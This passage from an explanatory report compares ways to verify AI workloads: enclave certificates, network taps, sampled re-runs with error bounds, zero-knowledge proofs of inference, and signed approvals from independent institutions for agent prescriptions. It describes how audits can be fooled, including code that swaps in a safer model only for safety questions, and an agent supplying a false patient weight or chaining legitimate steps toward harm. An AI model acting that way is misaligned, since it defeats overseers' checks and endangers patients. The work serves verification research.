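Requiring signatures from two American vendors wouldn't reassure a rival state. But Huawei has also built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, so the United States and China could in principle require matching certificates from both countries' hardware. This would still double the computing and leave both machines open to attack by an owner with physical access. Slight differences in rounding would also make some results disagree even when neither side cheated.

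The idea works better for equipment the verifier controls. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, so that a back door in one would show up as a different result.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) separate the checking from the AI chip. Early proposals put the whole server in a tamper-proof enclosure that would block forbidden work. A later version uses network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers. Both sides could examine a simple tap much more thoroughly than they could a modern GPU, and some versions could work in existing data centres.

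A tap on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a sample of the traffic. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared job. Taps also conflict with GPU enclaves, which encrypt the traffic that the taps need to read. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the encryption keys only to protected chips under the owner's supervision, or leaving confidential computing off in normal use. A data centre that left it off would lose most of the enclave certificates discussed so far.

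### Re-running a sample of the work

An auditor can check a declared job without trusting the owner's hardware by repeating part of it on other computers. For a deployed model, the auditor reruns randomly chosen questions and compares the answers with the originals. For training, the auditor repeats the steps between two saved versions of the model. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a small "trusted cluster", where the auditor supplies and secures the computers and the owner controls what information leaves the building.

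If another model wrote a fraction ε of the answers, and every check on such an answer would expose it, the chance that n random checks all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Zhou uses this reasoning to bound how much cheating could have escaped notice:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

α can be read as the risk of error the verifier accepts. If α is 5%, passing 100 checks bounds the substituted share at about 3%, and passing 1,000 bounds it at about 0.3%. This would be good evidence that a developer doesn't use a cheap model at busy hours, but poor evidence that it never altered a handful of answers about its own drugs.

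Even when the developer is honest, a repeat run may not match the original exactly. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how reproducible their answers were. With the least reproducible models, the auditor must either tolerate larger differences, which makes cheating easier to hide, or wrongly accuse some honest developers.

Malicious code is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues describe a program that swaps in a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. The program would make the same swap when the auditor re-ran it, so the answers would match. Someone still has to review the code. Re-running work also can't show that the records are complete, because the auditor can sample only from the records it receives.

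### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The medical developer would publish a commitment to its model, which works like a hash of the weights, and accompany each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Opening the server would not help the owner forge a proof, because forgery would require breaking the proof system's cryptography. Of the alternatives discussed here, this one deals most directly with physical access.

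The usual objection to such proofs is that they slow the model down. In June 2026, Gloria Z put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, but newer systems have reduced it to less than two. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for zkLLM, an older system. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes the system of that name and also reports on Anthropic's FlashProve. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead relative to ordinary use.

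| System | Model | Speed of proving | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 41 to 50 times as long |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token) | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 71 to 93 times as long |

The last column doesn't show that Sable is more efficient than FlashProve, because they use different baselines. Sable's is its own software, while FlashProve's is a fast commercial-style set-up reading a prompt. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, 1,000 medical answers would cost $64 and keep one GPU busy for about 26 hours. A hospital might well pay this for prescriptions but not for every casual question.

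However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a developer using it with a secret model would leak the model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the output.

Both systems also produce proofs about a modified model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary GPUs round numbers in ways that vary with the software and the number of simultaneous users. Both systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, the two versions chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. For the proof to apply to the model that is tested and used, the regulator would have to test the whole-number version and the medical developer would have to serve it to patients.

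Song tries to avoid this by proving a random sample of the ordinary computation, with a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and require about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

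*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise that takes less computation. The server commits to every intermediate value in about 6 milliseconds, and the verifier asks to see a few of them. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and each check reveals some of the weights.

Proofs of training are further from being practical. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), checking 512 tokens of training took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took at least another two minutes per billion parameters. Since developers train large models on trillions of tokens, such proofs could only spot-check a run.

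The "certificates of validity" that Gabbay proposes prove that an action meets a written policy, which may take far less work than proving a whole model's computation, though Gabbay hasn't benchmarked this yet. The certificates are reliable only if the software that translates the policy into equations has no bugs. And if the policy limits a dose according to the patient's weight, the agent could supply a false weight and still produce a valid proof, unless someone else vouches for the weight.

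### Signatures from independent institutions

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, gets that evidence from the institutions that already hold it. In this design, an AI agent can plan freely but can't carry out high-risk actions itself. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would proceed as follows:

1. The agent tells a central hub what it wants to prescribe, and the hub issues a random identifier for this request.
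2. The agent collects signed statements from the patient records system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing authority. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures and applies fixed rules, for example that the patient is an adult and the licence covers this drug.
4. If everything passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent permission for that one action. Otherwise it refuses.

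The medical developer couldn't forge these statements even if it owned every chip that runs the agent, because it doesn't have the institutions' keys. The hospital must instead trust the institutions to be right and to guard their keys. A licence could also be revoked between the check and the prescription, so the statements need short expiry times. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting several signatures adds delay and engineering work, which makes the method better suited to prescriptions than to routine tasks. An agent might also pursue a harmful plan through steps that are each legitimate.

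The signatures don't show which model proposed the prescription or whether filter F ran. That may be acceptable for a prescription, because the drug can't reach the patient without the hub's approval. But when the service only gives advice, a patient can act on it before any institution is involved. The method gives even less protection against a state that trains a model in secret, because the state controls many of its own institutions and doesn't need anyone's signature to switch on its computers.
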